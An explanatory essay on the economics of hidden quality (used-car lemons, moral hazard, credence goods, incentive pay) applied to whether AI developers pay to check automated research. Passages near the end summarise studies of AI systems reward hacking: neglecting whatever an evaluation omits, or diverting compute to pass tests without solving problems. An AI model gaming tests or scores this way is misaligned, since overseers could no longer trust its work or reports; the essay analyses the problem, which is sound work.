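# Why competing firms underinvest in quality that buyers cannot see, and whether AI developers will pay to check automated research

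## What buyers can and cannot see about quality

In economics, hidden quality is a feature of a product or service that matters to buyers but that they cannot observe when they pay. Examples include the condition of a used car's brakes and the hygiene of a restaurant kitchen. Economists have built models of markets for such products and services since about 1970, and in many of these models sellers supply too little hidden quality. The same reasoning applies to checks, such as code reviews and audits, that test whether a result is correct or safe. A check costs the seller money, and the buyer often cannot tell whether anyone did it.

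AI developers, the companies that build systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a newer case. Their systems now do a growing share of the developers' own research, and the developers have to decide how much of it to check. Whether competition leads them to check enough depends partly on who can see whether they checked and partly on who gets hurt if they don't. People often treat these as one problem, but they call for different remedies.

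### Search, experience and credence

The usual way to classify qualities is by when the buyer can learn about them. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restates a distinction from a 1970 article. Buyers can determine a search quality, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before paying. They can determine an experience quality, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only by using the product. This difference affects sellers' incentive to be honest. A shop that advertises a red dress but stocks a brown one will usually lose the sale when the customer sees the dress. A canner who exaggerates the taste of its tuna still makes the first sale, and loses business only if the customer doesn't buy again. Nelson considers repeat purchases consumers' main control over experience qualities.

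Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a third kind, the credence quality, which the buyer cannot judge even after using the product. Car repair is the standard example. The car runs again, so the owner knows the repair was sufficient, but not whether the new part was necessary. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, name two sources of the problem. The customer lacks the expertise to assess what the car needs, and it is cheaper for one garage to do both the diagnosis and the repair, so the garage that says what the car needs also sells it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) open their survey, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, with the folk remedy of asking the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk. The old part is evidence that the mechanic changed it, and if the owner can recognise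 a worn part, it may also show that the change was needed.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) points out that economists use "credence good" in two senses. In the first, which covers repairs, buyers can tell afterwards how well off they are but don't know what they needed. In the second, buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it. The paper's examples of this second sense include organic food and tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. A single tin of tuna can therefore have both an experience quality (its taste) and a credence quality (how it was caught), so it is safer to apply the labels to qualities than to whole products.

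The same goes for an AI model. A customer can look up the price before subscribing and will learn within a few weeks whether the model is good at their own work. But they can't learn from using it whether anyone reran the safety tests behind its release, which makes that quality more like the dolphin example. The repair sense can also apply, because most customers don't know how much testing a model needs.

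### Why good cars leave the market

The best-known argument about hidden quality is in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). A lemon is American slang for a defective car. The owner of a used car has driven it for a while and has a fair idea whether it is a lemon, but a buyer does not. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, gives a simplified version with only two levels of quality, which is easy to illustrate with made-up numbers.

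| | Worth to its owner | Worth to a buyer who knows the quality |
|---|---|---|
| Good car | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Lemon | $2,000 | $4,000 |

Every car is worth $2,000 more to a buyer than to its owner, so ideally every car would change hands. Suppose that half the cars are lemons and that buyers know this but cannot tell which half. All cars must then sell at the same price. Buyers will pay at most $7,000, the average of what a good car ($10,000) and a lemon ($4,000) are worth to them. Owners of good cars want at least $8,000, so they keep them. Once buyers realize that only lemons are for sale, they offer no more than $4,000. Only the lemons sell, and the $2,000 gain on each good car is lost.

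In general, let λ be the share of lemons, w_H and w_L what buyers would pay for a good car and for a lemon, and v_H the least that the owner of a good car will accept. Good cars leave the market when

v_H > λ·w_L + (1 − λ)·w_H

The right-hand side is the value of an average car to a buyer. With the prices above, it reaches $8,000 when two thirds of the cars are good. If the share is higher than that, good cars sell, but for less than they are worth. So hidden quality doesn't always drive good sellers out of a market. Whether it does depends on how many bad sellers there are and how much more the good ones need to be paid.

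Akerlof's own model has a continuous range of qualities and produces a more drastic result. Quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × p/2, or three quarters of p, and so won't pay p. Cutting the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them and the average quality falls in proportion. No car sells at any price, even though each is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

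Akerlof chose cars as his example because they were concrete and easy to understand, and he did not claim the example was especially realistic. Health insurance was the more serious application. As premiums rise, the people who still buy are increasingly those who expect to need treatment, which raises costs further. A 1956 American survey found that 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with only 31% of those over 65. This fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because most medical insurance in the United States was group insurance, which Akerlof links to having a job, and many people over 65 had stopped working.

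### Fixed quality and chosen quality

In the used-car story, the quality of each car is fixed, and owners decide only whether to sell. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, so they pay an average price, and owners of good cars tend to leave the market. Economists call this adverse selection.

Moral hazard is the incentive to take less care when others bear part of the cost and cannot observe the care taken. It arises when someone can choose the quality. Holmstrom (1979) says the problem occurs because two parties cannot write a contract that depends on actions only one of them can observe. The natural remedy is to spend money on monitoring, but complete monitoring is usually impossible or far too expensive, so people rely on imperfect estimates.

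Shavell (1980) gives the example of restaurants in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Suppose that restaurants don't have to compensate customers for food poisoning, and that diners know how common it is across all restaurants but not at any particular one. If one restaurant pays for a cleaner kitchen, diners don't notice, and with many restaurants in town the average risk barely changes. The restaurant can't charge more, so it gains nothing from the expense. In Shavell's analysis, a town full of dirty kitchens would therefore stay that way. Even if all the kitchens started clean, they wouldn't stay clean, because each restaurant could save money by cleaning less without losing customers. This happens even though diners know the average risk exactly, because the average doesn't tell them which restaurants are safer.

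As in the lemons story, the seller bears the full cost of good quality while most of the return goes to sellers as a group. But the remedies differ. Under adverse selection, buyers only need to find out which sellers are good, perhaps once, because each seller's quality is fixed. A buyer learns little about next month from one inspection of a kitchen, so the owner needs a reason to keep cleaning. Insurers deal with both problems. They screen applicants because some are sicker than others. Where they cannot observe how careful a policyholder is, they typically offer only partial cover so that the policyholder still loses something in an accident, as Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for accidents*.

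AI developers probably present both problems. Some may have more careful researchers or better habits than others, and customers would like to know which ones do before choosing. Each developer also decides how much checking to pay for on each project. This second problem matters more for most of what follows, because a developer with an excellent record can still skip the next check.

### People who are not buying anything

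The problems described so far affect buyers who get a bad deal. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. Factory smoke is the textbook example, since it reaches residents downwind who may have no dealings with the factory.

Shavell separates the two situations by whether the victim is a customer or a stranger. If diners knew the risk at each restaurant, they would count it as part of the price of a meal, and restaurants would take proper care even if no law required them to pay damages. But pedestrians hit by taxis aren't choosing between taxi firms, so they can't withhold fares from a firm with bad brakes, even if they know about them.

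Suppose a weekly brake inspection costs a taxi firm $10 per cab and prevents accidents that would cost passengers $6 and pedestrians $9 on average. The inspection is worth $15, more than it costs, so the firm ought to do it.

- If passengers can't tell which cabs have had the inspection, they pay nothing extra for it. The firm would lose $10 and skips it.
- If passengers can tell, they pay up to $6 extra. The firm would still lose $4 and skips it.
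- If the firm also has to bear the pedestrians' $9, the inspection pays for itself.

A certificate on the windscreen can move the market from the first case to the second, but not to the third. The third case needs something that makes the firm bear the cost to pedestrians, such as a law on damages or a rule that requires inspections. Informed buyers can also make things worse for bystanders; for example, a passenger who is late for a train might prefer a taxi that jumps the lights.

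If the inspection were worth $12 to passengers, the certificate would be enough, because passengers would pay for the inspection and pedestrians would be protected for free. So when a check protects both customers and strangers, whether a certificate is enough depends largely on how much of the benefit goes to customers.

Externalities can also be benefits. A laboratory that reruns a published experiment and finds a mistake saves its competitors from building on the mistake. The competitors pay nothing for this, which is one reason to expect too few reruns even when nobody is in danger.

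### Automated research and the checks on it

In automated research, AI systems do much of the work of proposing, running, analysing or writing up studies. An AI system might suggest a change to how a developer trains its models, write the code to test it, run the experiment overnight and have a report ready in the morning. The report can read equally well whether it is right or rests on a bug, a lucky run or a misinterpreted measurement.

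There are several ways to find out, and they catch different mistakes:

- Rerunning the experiment, ideally with fresh data or different random starting values, catches flukes and made-up numbers. If the code has a bug, a rerun with the same code will repeat it.
- Reading the code catches bugs, such as test questions that have leaked into the training data. It takes a skilled reader, and long programs take a long time.
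- Machine-checking a proof means writing it in a formal language so that a program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. This is about as close to certainty as checking gets, but it only works for mathematics and for claims that someone can state mathematically. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement says what it is supposed to say.
- Expert review asks whether the experiment bears on the conclusion at all. A test can run perfectly and measure the wrong thing. Experts are scarce, though, and they disagree.
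- An outside audit brings in someone who doesn't work for the developer. The auditor may do any of the things above. What the audit adds is a person with less reason to want a particular answer, at least if the developer doesn't control the auditor's pay.

Most of these leave little trace that a customer could see. The main exception is a machine-checked proof. If the developer publishes the proof file, anyone with the checking program can rerun the check.

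Three parties may rely on the result. The first is the developer, which uses research to decide what to build next. If a report contains the false claim that a new method halves the cost of training, the developer spends money on the method and doesn't get the savings it expected. It bears that loss and can look at the evidence beforehand, so it has a clear reason to check. Some quality is still hidden from the developer, because a manager who reads only the summary of an AI system's work is in much the same position as the car owner at the garage.

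Customers are the second party. A hospital might buy a model because the developer's tests showed that it rarely gets drug doses wrong. The hospital would pay for careful testing if it could recognise it, so the problem here is mainly hidden quality. The third party is the public, including people who have never used the product. If a developer relies on a faulty test to conclude that a model won't help anyone break into a water company's computers, the households that the company supplies may be harmed, and they could not have chosen a more careful developer.

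A single report can matter to all three. Suppose it says that a new training method is cheaper and leaves the model just as safe. The developer will learn from its own accounts whether the method is cheaper. It may not learn whether the model is as safe until something goes wrong, and then much of the harm may fall on other people. Both claims need checking, and they may need different checks, which raises the question of who has reason to pay for each.

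## Why a firm skips a check that buyers cannot see

Suppose a company is about to release a piece of software and has to decide whether to pay for a check first. A simple model of the decision needs six numbers:

- c is the cost of the check.
- p0 is the chance of a serious defect if the company skips the check, and p1 is the chance if it doesn't.
- H is the total harm that a defect does, to customers and everyone else.
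- d is the detection probability, the chance that someone finds the defect and traces it to the company.
- L is what the company then loses, for example in departing customers, repairs and damages.

The check lowers the chance of a defect by p0 − p1, so:

The company checks if c ≤ (p0 − p1) × d × L

Society gains from the check if c ≤ (p0 − p1) × H

Suppose a check costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of a defect from 10% to 2%. A defect would do $2 million of harm. There is a 50% chance that someone would trace it to the company, which would then lose $1 million. The check is worth 8% × $2 million = $160,000 to society, but only 8% × 50% × $1 million = $40,000 to the company. Skipping it therefore saves the company $10,000 on average, after counting the expected losses from defects, and costs society $110,000.

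On average, the company bears a quarter of the harm from a defect ($500,000 of $2 million), so it skips any check that costs more than a quarter of its value to society. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) expect companies to have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In the model, d is low when harm is hard to trace, and L tends to be low when harm is diffuse, because no single victim has lost enough to sue. Delay can lower both, since evidence disappears and managers may care less about losses that will fall on their successors.

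For the company to care about a defect as much as society does, d × L would have to equal H. With a 50% chance of detection, a defect that does $2 million of harm would have to cost the company $4 million when detected. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for an employee who approves an AI system's work. If the chance of an audit times the fine equals the damage from a defect, the level of checking that is best for the employee is also best for society. The proof assumes that the employer can collect the fine.

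Most companies do some checking, and the model allows for that. Suppose the $50,000 check has three parts and an outside audit is also available.

| | Cost | Cut in the chance of a defect | Worth to society | Worth to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | $10,000 | 3 points | $60,000 | $15,000 |
| A second engineer reads the code | $20,000 | 3 points | $60,000 | $15,000 |
| A rerun with fresh data | $20,000 | 2 points | $40,000 | $10,000 |
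| An outside audit | $45,000 | 1 point | $20,000 | $5,000 |

The company runs only the automated tests. Society would also want the second engineer and the rerun, but not the audit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the general case, in which companies that deploy AI choose how much to verify and each extra unit of verification costs more than the last. In this model, a company that bears only a fraction of the social loss always verifies too little.

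A company can also spend too much on preventing a mistake, because one that is embarrassing but nearly harmless might cost it far more in lost business than the total harm it causes. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) states that sellers who choose how much of their conduct to verify will verify too little if more verification would, on balance, benefit buyers and other sellers, and too much if it would harm them.

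### Why a higher price does not pay for it

Like the diners who can't see into the kitchen, customers won't pay more for a check they can't see, even if it is worth more to them than it costs. Suppose there are 1,000 customers, that a defect would harm only them, and that L is lost business rather than compensation. The check then costs $50 per customer and is worth $160 to each, so they would gladly pay for it if they could see it. Announcing the check doesn't help much, because a rival that skipped it can make the same announcement.

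The rival also has lower costs. A company that checks spends $50 per customer on the check and expects to lose another $10 from the defects that remain, for a total of $60. The rival doesn't check and expects to lose $50 from defects, so its break-even price is $10 lower. If competition pushes prices down to that level, the company that checks loses money on every sale.

A monopolist would have the same reason to skip the check, because it costs the firm $50 per customer and saves only $40. But an owner with comfortable profits can afford to lose $10,000 for the sake of conscience, which an owner whose prices barely cover costs can't do for long.

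All of this can happen even if customers understand the company's incentives. They then assume that it skipped the check and pay only what an unchecked product is worth to them. A company that could prove it had checked could charge more but, as with the taxi inspections, only for the benefit to its own customers.

### Delay

Checks also take time. If a check takes T weeks and each week of delay costs the company w, the company checks only if

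c + T × w ≤ (p0 − p1) × d × L

Say the check takes two weeks and each week of delay costs the company $30,000 in profit. The delay then costs $60,000, more than the $40,000 the check is worth to the company. The company would turn the check down even if a government agency offered to do it for free.

Society may lose much less from the delay than the company does. If customers who won't wait buy from a rival, the rival gains much of what the company loses. Suppose $25,000 of the $30,000 the company loses each week goes to rivals, so that society loses only $5,000. The check then costs society $60,000 in total, well below the $160,000 it is worth, but it costs the company $110,000. The gap between the company's cost and society's is widest where customers switch easily. Bengio and colleagues warn that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.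 If no rival sells anything comparable, more of the company's loss is also a loss to society, because customers have to wait for something useful.

### What the company rewards its staff for

So far the company has been a single decision-maker, but in practice checking falls to employees, and managers often can't tell whether they have done it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, or give it to an AI system and then decide how hard to check the output. Checking takes effort from the worker, and the employer may have more at stake in the result. In the paper's main numerical example, success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. The worker may then skip checks that the employer would want, even without being biased or trusting the AI too much. A small drop in skill at spotting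 errors can also move a worker from checking the output to not checking it at all.

Pay can make this worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the standard analysis in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests don't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The formal argument is short, and it works equally well for a researcher:

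1. The researcher divides the week between producing results and checking them. The manager can count the results but can't see the checking.
2. An hour of either is equally tiring, and the researcher is content to work 40 hours without any bonus.
3. Results that nobody has checked are worth nothing to the company.
4. The researcher gets a fixed wage plus a bonus for each result.

If the bonus is zero, the researcher has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the 40 hours as the manager asks. With any bonus above zero, each hour moved from checking to producing earns the researcher more money for no extra effort, so the researcher stops checking and the results become worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero. Economists often explain weak bonuses by inaccurate measurement and workers' dislike of risky pay, but zero is the best bonus here even if neither is present.

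Suppose a result takes four hours to produce and four to check, and is worth $1,000 if checked and nothing if not. A researcher on a fixed wage delivers five checked results in a 40-hour week, worth $5,000. With a bonus of $10 per result, the researcher delivers ten and checks none. The manager sees output double, but the company has paid an extra $100 for results that are worth nothing.

Few people would drop all checking for $10, and results that nobody has checked are usually worth something. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive a less extreme rule. If the company can measure production accurately, the best bonus for an hour of production is

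bonus = V_p − k × V_c

where V_p and V_c are what one more hour of producing and one more hour of checking are worth to the company, and k is how many hours of checking the researcher drops for each extra hour of producing. If an hour of producing is worth $300, an hour of checking is worth $500 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is $50. At k = 0.6 it is zero. Sometimes one task makes the other easier, as when a programmer writes tests while writing the code. Then k is negative and the bonus should be larger.

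Some real contracts fit this. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that rewards for finishing on time are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, but surprisingly rare in home remodelling. Another plausible explanation they mention is that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would cancel a deadline clause.

A research team that earns promotions or computing time for the number of results it reports is in much the same position as the researcher with a bonus. Meta and Amazon recently rewarded a similar count by ranking employees on how many tokens (the chunks of text that AI systems process) they used. Employees set bots to work on useless tasks, and the companies soon dropped the rankings, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026).

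A count can also rise for other reasons. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a firm that told its engineers to double their output of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the firm has accepted). The average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The order explained little of the increase, most of which was associated with how much developers used AI. So the target may have done little to change how engineers divided their time, although the count doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked the changes.

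The worker can also be an AI system. Developers train these systems partly on scores, and a score covers only some of what makes work good. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to this case and conclude that the system will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. They expect the problem to grow as systems get more tools, because tools can interact. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of tools (ten tools make 45 pairs), so the evaluation covers a shrinking share of possible faults unless its budget grows about as fast as the number of pairs. The proof gives the direction of the distortion, but estimating its size requires measuring how strongly the score drives a particular system's behaviour.

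Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to split the job between two groups. One produces results and can earn bonuses, while the other checks those results for a fixed wage. This suits checks that someone else can do afterwards, such as rerunning an experiment, but it is less useful for the care that goes into designing the experiment.

Another option is to reward only results that pass an independent check. Xu and colleagues simulated this using language models as both the supervisors and the programmers. On a set of software repair tasks, supervisors told to get correct results cheaply succeeded 48.2% of the time. Those told to encourage more token use succeeded 48.8% of the time and used more than twice as many tokens. But on the hardest tasks, the supervisors told to work cheaply did much worse (25.0% against 39.8%), apparently because they stopped too early. The researchers told the supervisors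 how to behave, so the simulation doesn't show that a change in pay would make real supervisors behave that way.

### Where the argument weakens

A check's value to the company is closer to its value to society when the company uses the product itself. A defect then costs the company money whether or not outsiders trace the cause, so d is close to 1. If the company in the example ran its own business on the software and bore half of the $2 million harm, the check would be worth $80,000 to it, and it would pay the $50,000. A developer that relies on its own research is partly in this position.

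Competition can also lead firms to spend more on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models rival firms, such as travel agencies, that build chatbots on one provider's AI model and bear the cost of the chatbots' mistakes. A firm with fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may still spend too little, because its fees don't capture the full value of its safety work. Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes.

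Even when a firm uses the product itself, the harm to others remains. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to things like passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The owners lose output, which gives them a reason to pay for verification. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms, and each owner ignores its own small contribution to that risk. More verification by every firm doesn't necessarily make people better off in this model, because wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly undoes the reduction in diversion. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can do better.

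Staff may also care whether their work is right. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage depends on something like this, since it assumes people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Suppose the researcher gets $20 worth of satisfaction from an hour of checking. A bonus worth less than $20 an hour then won't crowd out the checking, but a larger one will. Career rewards can easily be larger. Kuhle (2026) assumes in *AI-Augmented Research* that an author can gain from every extra paper, even one nobody uses, if employers count publications when they hire.

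Developers do a lot of checking that customers don't pay for directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI code from 224 organisations. About 80% of the code changes with no sign of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but that gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Anyone can see whether an open-source change was reviewed, so public scrutiny may explain the 80% rate as much as developers' conscience does.

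Customers who can't see a check may still see a sign that usually comes with it, such as a public log of code reviews. Suppose they agree to pay extra for products with the sign, which appears on 90% of products that have the check and 20% of those that don't. Checking then raises the chance of the extra payment by 70 percentage points. The company in the example was $10,000 short of finding the check worthwhile, so an extra payment of about $14,300 in total, or about $14 per customer, is enough to make it check.

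This only works if the sign is hard to fake. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to statewide test questions to improve her own performance rating. If the company can produce a convincing review log for $5,000 by having engineers approve changes they haven't read, it will make more profit than by paying $50,000 for a real check.

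## Credence goods: when quality stays hidden after purchase

A company that skips a check loses money only if someone finds the defect. After a car repair there may be no defect to find, even if the garage did more work than necessary or billed for work it didn't do. Dulleck and Kerschbamer built a simple model of this problem in 2006 and reproduced most earlier results on credence goods by dropping one or two of its assumptions. Their main result, more optimistic than the lemons model's, is that under a few conditions prices alone keep the expert honest, even though the customer still can't judge the work.

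### Gasket or radiator

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, explain the model with a leaking car radiator. Suppose half of the cars with this leak have a minor problem and need only a new gasket, which costs the garage $200 to fit. The other half have a major problem and need a new radiator, which costs the garage $600. A new radiator stops the leak in either case. The owner knows the odds but not which problem the car has, while the mechanic can tell by looking. A working car is worth $1,000 to its owner, and a leaking one is worth nothing.

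The mechanic can cheat in three ways:

- Undertreatment: the car needs a radiator and gets a gasket. The leak comes back, and the $200 is wasted.
- Overtreatment: the car needs a gasket and gets a radiator. This wastes $400.
- Overcharging: the car needs a gasket and gets one, but the bill is for a radiator. This only moves money from the owner to the garage, though people who expect it may put off repairs.

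The owner can detect only undertreatment, because the car works in the other two cases.

The model has four main assumptions:

- Homogeneity: all customers have the same chance of a major problem and place the same value on a working car.
- Commitment: once the mechanic has diagnosed the problem, the customer has the repair done there.
- Liability: the garage cannot fit a gasket when the car needs a radiator.
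- Verifiability: the garage cannot charge for a radiator when it fitted a gasket, because the customer can see and prove which part went in.

If the first two hold, either liability or verifiability is enough for every car to get the right repair.

If both liability and verifiability fail, the garage fits a gasket every time and charges its higher price. Owners expect this and will pay no more than a gasket is worth to them. If competition leaves the garage a profit of $100 per car, the price is $300 and the owner gets a working car half the time, for an average gain of $500 − $300 = $200. With honest repairs, the average price would be $500 and the owner would gain $500 on average. The market can also disappear. If four in five cars needed a radiator, a gasket would be worth only $200 on average and nobody would pay $300 for it, although honest repairs would still be worth more than they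 cost.

### Why either one is enough

Under liability alone, the car has to work, but the owner can't tell which part the garage fitted. If radiators had a higher price, the garage would bill every customer for one. Owners therefore look only at the higher of the two prices, and competition leads garages to charge a single price for both repairs. If h is the share of cars with the major problem, and C_minor and C_major are the costs of the two repairs, the price is

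C_minor + h × (C_major − C_minor) + profit = $200 + 0.5 × $400 + $100 = $500

The garage earns $300 on each gasket and loses $100 on each radiator. It has no reason to fit a radiator that the car doesn't need, since that would cost it $400 more and bring in no extra revenue. It also can't overcharge by billing for a radiator when it fitted a gasket, because both repairs have the same price. Dulleck and Kerschbamer see a similar arrangement in American health maintenance organisations, which provide medical care to members for a fixed fee.

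Verifiability alone works differently. The owner can see the part but can't claim anything if the leak returns. Overcharging is impossible, but the garage can still choose whichever repair earns it more. It has no reason to prefer the wrong repair only if its markup, the price minus the cost, is the same on both:

P_major − C_major = P_minor − C_minor

Here are three price lists that each earn the garage $100 per car:

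| Gasket price | Radiator price | Markups | What the garage fits | Owner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $700 | $100 and $100 | The right part | $500 |
| $250 | $700 | $50 and $100 | Always a radiator | $300 |
| $300 | $650 | $100 and $50 | Always a gasket | $200 |

Owners who know the garage's costs can work out from the price list what it will do. A garage with the second list could switch to equal markups by charging $450 for a gasket and $850 for a radiator. It would then earn $250 per car instead of $100, and the owner's average gain would rise to $350. So garages with unequal markups lose business to garages with equal ones. The model assumes that a mechanic who earns the same from either repair does the right one.

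The honest prices in this example are 100 times those in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025). That paper derives prices of 3 and 7 under verifiability and 5 under liability, with an average profit of 1 in each case, as a benchmark for experiments in which AI systems act as the expert.

If liability and verifiability both hold, only overtreatment remains, and a markup on the gasket at least as large as the one on the radiator is enough to prevent it. Taxis come close to this case. The meter records the route and passengers pay on arrival, so the main worry is a detour. A fixed charge at the start of each ride makes short rides more attractive to the driver.

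### When prices stop working

Commitment matters most under liability alone. At a single price of $500, owners with minor leaks subsidise those with major ones. A rival can offer gaskets for $300 and turn away everyone who needs a radiator. Owners then try the rival first, so the original garage sees only cars that need radiators and has to raise its price. The owners of those cars pay for two diagnoses. In the model, where competition removes all profit, this undercutting works if a diagnosis costs the owner less than (1 − h) × (C_major − C_minor), which is $200 here. Verifiability prevents it because garages can then price each repair close to its own cost.

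When customers differ, they get too much or too little repair mainly where the expert has market power. If they differ in how likely they are to have a major problem, a monopolist can offer honest advice to people whose problem is probably minor, and a cheaper deal without a proper diagnosis to people whose problem is probably major. Everyone who takes the second deal gets a radiator, including some who needed only a gasket. If customers differ instead in how much they value a working car, some get less repair than they need.

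Equal markups also depend on customers knowing what each repair costs the garage, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is a very strong assumption. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a 2016 model by Hilger in which customers don't know these costs. A second kind of garage might be better at radiators and worse at gaskets, with costs of $550 and $250. Its honest prices would be $650 and $350. But if it copies the first garage's prices of $700 and $300, it makes $150 on a radiator and only $50 on a gasket, so it fits radiators in every car. Owners can't tell the two kinds of garage apart, so they can no longer count on every garage to be honest.

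Customers may also refuse to pay equal markups. Many people fear that a garage will sell them an engine when they need a fuse, even if they can see the part and won't pay unless the car runs. In the model, equal markups prevent this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that the fear persists because few customers would accept the same dollar markup on a fuse as on an engine. They advise choosing a mechanic with a long queue, because a fully booked garage has no reason to oversell if it earns the same per hour on both jobs, which customers find easier to accept.

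Liability has problems too. A repaired car may break down months later for an unrelated reason, and a long guarantee gives the owner less reason to look after it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer still consider liability more robust than verifiability, and it did much better in a large laboratory experiment. One possible reason is that with equal markups, the expert loses nothing by doing the wrong repair, so even slight ill will towards the customer is enough to cause one.

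In the model of *Doing Less for More* (2025), an expert can profit from a failed repair because the customer still has the problem and may come back. The expert may therefore undertreat on purpose, and overtreatment and undertreatment can coexist.

### When the expert has to look first

So far, diagnosis has been free for the mechanic. Suppose a proper diagnosis now costs the garage $40 in labour, and the car's owner can't see whether it was done. With equal markups of $100, a garage that diagnoses earns $60 and a garage that guesses earns $100. Bester and Dahm point out in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* that the prices that made the mechanic willing to report the problem honestly also remove the incentive to diagnose it.

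A warranty on gaskets doesn't solve this by itself, because the garage can fit radiators in every car without looking. The markup on gaskets also has to be higher. With markups of $150 on a gasket and $50 on a radiator, and a payment of $200 to the owner if a gasket fails, the garage's average profit per car is:

- $60 if it diagnoses the problem ($100 average markup minus $40)
- $50 if it always fits a radiator
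- $50 if it always fits a gasket ($150 minus half of $200)

Diagnosis now pays, but the gasket price has to cover the cost of the diagnosis. A discounter that gives no advice can sell gaskets for less to owners who know they need one. If all of those owners leave, the garage diagnoses every car but earns money only on radiators, so it loses $15 per car. Dulleck and Kerschbamer later modeled this problem and found that diagnosis survives only if shopping around is costly enough compared with the diagnosis.

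Another option is to charge a fixed price for a working car. At $500, the garage earns $60 if it diagnoses. If it fits a gasket first and a radiator only when the leak returns, its average cost is $200 + 0.5 × $600 = $500 and it earns nothing. The garage diagnoses first because it pays for its own wrong guesses. Bester and Dahm show that the best outcome is always achievable if the customer doesn't mind waiting for the second repair. If the customer does mind, the garage should earn less after a failed repair. But when only the customer knows whether the repair failed, a lower price after failure gives the customer a reason to report a failure that didn't happen.

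Their solution is to have different firms diagnose and repair. If the customer reports a failure, the diagnosing firm gets less and the repairing firm gets more. The customer pays the same total whether or not they report a failure, so they gain nothing by lying. This assumes that the two jobs can be separated, which isn't always true. A surgeon, for example, may learn what is wrong only during the operation.

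Liability can also mean paying damages when someone proves that a treatment was wrong. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient Liability in Expert Markets*, find that well-chosen damages can make experts honest and diligent, but that price competition can undo this. In their numerical example, a diagnosis is worth doing if it costs 25 or less. Under one set of damages, experts diagnose only when it costs 16 or less if they recognise the problem immediately in 20% of cases, and only when it costs 9 or less if they do so in 80%. Customers prefer low prices because higher ones would also reward experts who didn't need to make the extra effort. In the model, if the damages are right, either a minimum price or a duty to treat everyone who comes in can fix the problem.

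Second opinions offer some evidence of effort. In a 2003 model by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, there are so many possible repairs that two mechanics who guess will never agree, so matching recommendations prove that both inspected the car. But some mechanics still skip the inspection, because if they all did it, nobody would pay for a second opinion, and mechanics could then stop inspecting.

### The same model for research

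A laboratory that uses AI systems to analyse data for a drug company is in a similar position to the garage. Some results need only a quick read, while others need a full rerun with fresh data, and the drug company can't tell which are which.

| At the garage | In research |
|---|---|
| Undertreatment | Releasing an unchecked result that needed a rerun |
| Overtreatment | Rerunning a result that needed only a quick read |
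| Overcharging | Billing for a rerun that nobody did |
| Diagnosis | Working out how much checking a result needs |
| Verifiability | A record that proves which checks the laboratory ran |
| Liability | Responsibility for the loss if the result fails |

The right way to pay a laboratory depends on how the buyer is protected. A flat fee per result suits a laboratory that is liable for failures, because it saves money by checking the results that need it. Without that liability, the same fee rewards the laboratory for skipping every rerun. If the buyer relies on a record of checks instead, the laboratory should make the same profit on a quick read as on a rerun, and the work of deciding which one a result needs has to be paid for separately.

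Verifiability requires a record that outsiders can test. A customer who gets the old radiator back has better evidence of a replacement than one who sees only a line on the bill. *Quality Uncertainty Erodes Trust in Science* argues that readers can't judge a study without details of its design, data and analysis. A badge that promises such openness is weaker evidence. Among the articles with an open-data badge in one journal issue, only one in fourteen fully reproduced when checked, according to *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026). The paper recommends records of where code, data and models came from, along with actual reruns.

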